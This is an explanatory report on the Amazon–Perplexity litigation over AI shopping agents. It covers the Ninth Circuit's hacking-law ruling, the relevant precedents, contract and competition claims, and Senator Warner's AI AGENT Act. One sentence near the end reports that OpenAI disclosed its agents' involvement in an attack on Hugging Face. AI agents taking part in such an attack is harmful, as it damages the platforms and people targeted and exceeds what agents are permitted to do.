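The order never took effect because the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit paused it on 17 March, the day it was due to start, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). In a brief filed two weeks later, Perplexity argued that platforms could otherwise use criminal law to block competing software that their own users had chosen to install, as PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* (2026) reported.

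### The August ruling for Perplexity

On 4 August a three-judge panel threw out the order, basing its decision on how Comet works. When a user asks Comet for paper towels, the browser on the user's computer fetches Amazon's page, and the agent sends a screenshot to Perplexity's servers. Those servers return an instruction, such as to click the third result, and the user's browser sends that click to Amazon. Amazon's servers therefore exchange data only with the user's computer, not with Perplexity's servers.

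According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the court reasoned that the user is the one who enters Amazon's servers. It found that Perplexity doesn't communicate with those servers directly, and that receiving screenshots and sending instructions through the agent is not entering. The agent doesn't count as entering either, because the CFAA applies to persons. The court wrote, "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). The claim under California law failed for the same reason, since that law also applies to the person who gains access or causes it.

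The judges were also wary because the same words define a crime. When a criminal law is ambiguous, courts generally choose the reading that favours the accused. A win for Amazon could have exposed ordinary Comet users to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access.

This was a clear win for Perplexity, but the court did not rule that a customer's permission outweighs a shop's refusal. Authorisation matters only if the defendant accessed the computer, and the judges found that Perplexity probably hadn't. They came closest to the argument from choice when considering the public interest, writing that a ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). That was a reason not to impose a temporary ban before trial, but it did not give customers a right to bring an agent into any shop.

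The court limited its ruling to the hacking laws, Comet's agent and the evidence before it. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) says the ruling could still give AI developers some protection.

### Three precedents and an agent that signs in

*Facebook v. Power Ventures* is the most helpful precedent for retailers. Power Ventures ran a website that brought together a person's social media accounts. With its users' permission, it had promotional messages sent through Facebook. Facebook told it to stop and blocked its internet addresses, but Power Ventures continued from other addresses. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit held that the users' consent was not enough once Facebook had objected. The judges compared the situation to borrowing jewellery from a friend's safe deposit box, where the bank can turn the borrower away even if the friend has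 handed over the key.

Perplexity's behaviour looks very similar to Power Ventures', since it also had its users' consent, received an objection and got around a block. In August the judges distinguished the two cases by who contacted the website's computers. In 2016 the court had assumed that Power Ventures accessed Facebook's computers, and concentrated on whether it was authorised. The judges also considered *Meta v. BrandTotal*, in which a lower court found that a browser add-on did not access Meta's computers when it collected data already sent to the user's computer. Comet's agent does more than that add-on, but it also works from the user's computer.

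Muse runs in Meta's cloud, so Amazon's servers receive a customer's request for paper towels from one of Meta's computers. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises companies that make agents to avoid this kind of direct connection. If Amazon sued Meta over Muse's visits in September, it would have a better chance of proving access to its computers than it had against Perplexity. The court might then have to decide whether the customer's consent was enough, and *Power Ventures*, which Meta won in 2016 when it was called Facebook, would count heavily against Meta.

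Meta could reply that each customer has a separate virtual machine, so the customer is the one using it, wherever it is located. A copyright case about the cable company Cablevision, which the law professor Eric Goldman recalled in comments published with McCarthy's article, gives this reply some support. Cablevision stored television recordings on its own equipment, but the court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. However, a Muse user doesn't press a button for each step, and a copyright case doesn't bind a court interpreting a hacking law.

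*hiQ v. LinkedIn* helps agents mainly before they sign in. hiQ collected information from public LinkedIn profiles, and in 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that taking data from pages open to everyone was not access "without authorization". By that reasoning, Muse can compare paper towel prices while signed out without breaking the hacking law. The ruling offers much less protection once Muse enters a password to reach the customer's past orders. The district court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban.

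The Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) is harder to apply. Van Buren was a police sergeant who took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because that means entering parts of a computer that are off limits, such as restricted files, and not using permitted parts for a bad purpose.

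The Supreme Court's reasoning in Van Buren strongly favours the customer. Amazon lets customers open their own accounts and order paper towels, and using software to do so doesn't turn the account into a restricted file. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* applies the same reasoning to Perplexity, because Comet enters an account only after a customer has logged in. That application is less certain, because Van Buren had his own authorisation, whereas Amazon had told Perplexity that it had none. The Court also left open whether only technical barriers can make part of a computer off limits, or whether a contract can too. Amazon's August 2025 barrier would be a technical one.

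| Situation | Closest precedent | Whom it favours under the hacking law |
|---|---|---|
| Muse compares prices while signed out | *hiQ* | Meta |
| Comet's agent buys through the customer's own computer | The August 2026 ruling | Perplexity |
| Muse signs in from Meta's cloud after Amazon has objected | *Power Ventures* | Probably Amazon |
| The customer uses the account in a way that Amazon's terms forbid | *Van Buren* | The customer |

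### Amazon turns to contract law

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, calling Comet's agent "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September.

The case then went back to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, the day after it began blocking Muse. Constantin (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that the new complaint relies on contract law instead of hacking law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals judges something that its own servers contradicted.

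This accusation could matter a great deal if it concerns which computers contacted Amazon, because the August ruling depends on that fact. The judges took their clearest technical account from *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which several technology and digital rights organisations filed in support of Perplexity. They found that account consistent with both sides' descriptions of Comet. If Amazon can now show that Perplexity's servers did contact its own, it could ask the court to reconsider the hacking claims.

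No later ruling in the case appears to be public as of early December. Comet's agent is therefore not blocked by a court order, but Perplexity could still lose at trial.

The appeals court left room for the contract claims. In a footnote, it wrote that its decision does not stop Amazon from regulating access "via private terms of service for its users". Because the footnote refers to terms for users, Amazon would have to show that Perplexity also accepted them, perhaps by opening accounts to test Comet.

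Otherwise, Amazon could claim that Perplexity persuaded customers to break their contracts, or that its agent interfered with Amazon's servers. Under California law, the second claim generally requires some harm to the computers, and an order for paper towels seems unlikely to slow Amazon's servers. Goldman mentions a 2007 case that is more promising for Amazon, in which Ticketmaster won on several legal grounds against a company whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce tickets.

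Amazon could also enforce its terms against customers by threatening to close their accounts, though it probably wouldn't want to sue them for buying things. Goldman sees a difficult choice for courts. Enforcing every such term would force people to check the rules of each site they visit or risk breaking them by accident, but enforcing none would leave a shop that has clearly refused an agent without legal protection.

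### Is Amazon protecting its own agent from competition?

Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon was trying to stifle competition so it could promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements, according to Atkins (2026), in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*. If the country's largest online store admits only its own agent, customers have a reason to use that agent everywhere, even if another one is better, and Amazon's agents can already buy from other shops.

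Amazon told the district court in January that its own shopping agent differs from Perplexity's and that comparing them is a distraction, according to Mealey's *Amazon, Perplexity Wage Battle Over Importance Of Agentic AI Shopping Bots* (2026). Amazon is right that the differences matter under the hacking law, but they matter less under competition law, where a court would ask how the exclusion affects rival agents and their users.

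Even so, a competition claim against Amazon would be difficult in the United States. Companies, including dominant ones, can usually choose whom they do business with, and courts have allowed only narrow exceptions. Amazon could also point out that Muse grew quickly despite the block and can buy the same paper towels at Walmart. The Federal Trade Commission and a group of states sued Amazon for monopolisation in 2023, but that case began long before Muse and mainly concerns how Amazon treats its sellers.

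European competition law puts more duties on dominant companies, and the European Commission has already acted in a similar dispute in which Meta is the one denying access. In October 2025 Meta announced that it would ban competing AI assistants from WhatsApp from 15 January 2026, leaving only its own. The Commission opened an investigation into abuse of dominance and sent Meta formal objections on 6 March (European Commission, 2026). The case doesn't cover shops, but Meta would find it awkward to tell a court that Amazon must admit Muse while defending its own right to keep ChatGPT out of WhatsApp.

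Congress could answer the question through legislation. On 29 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, published a draft of the AI AGENT Act, which would require large online platforms to let customers appoint an outside agent. *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) lists its aims as promoting competition and making it cheaper to switch between services. The draft applies to platforms, including online shops, with more than 50 million American users a month. They would have to maintain connections through which agents can manage accounts and make transactions, as FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents* explains. The draft also sets requirements for agents.

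Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026) suggests that "truly independent" agents could reduce the power of large platforms by finding better deals and getting past manipulative page designs. Muse probably would not qualify as independent, since Meta is itself a large platform and plans to charge shops for sales.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), Warner then formally introduced the bill on the same day that OpenAI reported its agents' involvement in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Warner cited the attack to support a wider package that includes a bill on safety testing. If the AI AGENT Act doesn't become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, Warner will have to introduce it again.

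### What the outcomes would mean for Walmart and Home Depot

| Outcome | Walmart | Home Depot |
|---|---|---|
| Courts treat the customer as the one who enters, even when the agent runs in its maker's cloud, and contract claims fail | Could still set terms for agents on its gateway, but would have little legal power over agents that use the browser route | Could ask agents to identify themselves, but would need technical blocks or rewards to make them do it |
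| Courts enforce a shop's terms against agents' makers | Could enforce its rules on unregistered agents too | Could enforce its condition, once it puts it in its terms of use |
| Hacking law covers cloud agents after a shop objects | Could exclude Muse by sending Meta a letter | The same |
| The AI AGENT Act passes | Probably could not keep its gateway invitation-only | Would have to build a connection for agents if it has enough users, but could probably still ask who they are |

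Home Depot has more to gain than Walmart from a ruling that makes written terms enforceable, because Walmart can already cut off an agent on its gateway without going to court. To benefit from such a ruling, Home Depot would first have to put its condition in writing.

A ruling that applies the hacking law only to cloud agents might soon have little practical effect. Meta could move Muse's browser to the customer's phone or computer, which would put it in much the same position as Comet. Muse could then no longer shop while the customer's device was switched off, but the retailer would still receive an order from a program it hadn't approved.

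The Ninth Circuit's rulings also don't bind federal courts in Arkansas or Georgia, where Walmart and Home Depot are based. Either company could ask a court there to reach a different result. Walmart has little reason to try while Muse is bringing it orders. Home Depot might, if its talks with Meta fail and Muse keeps placing orders without disclosing whose agent it is.
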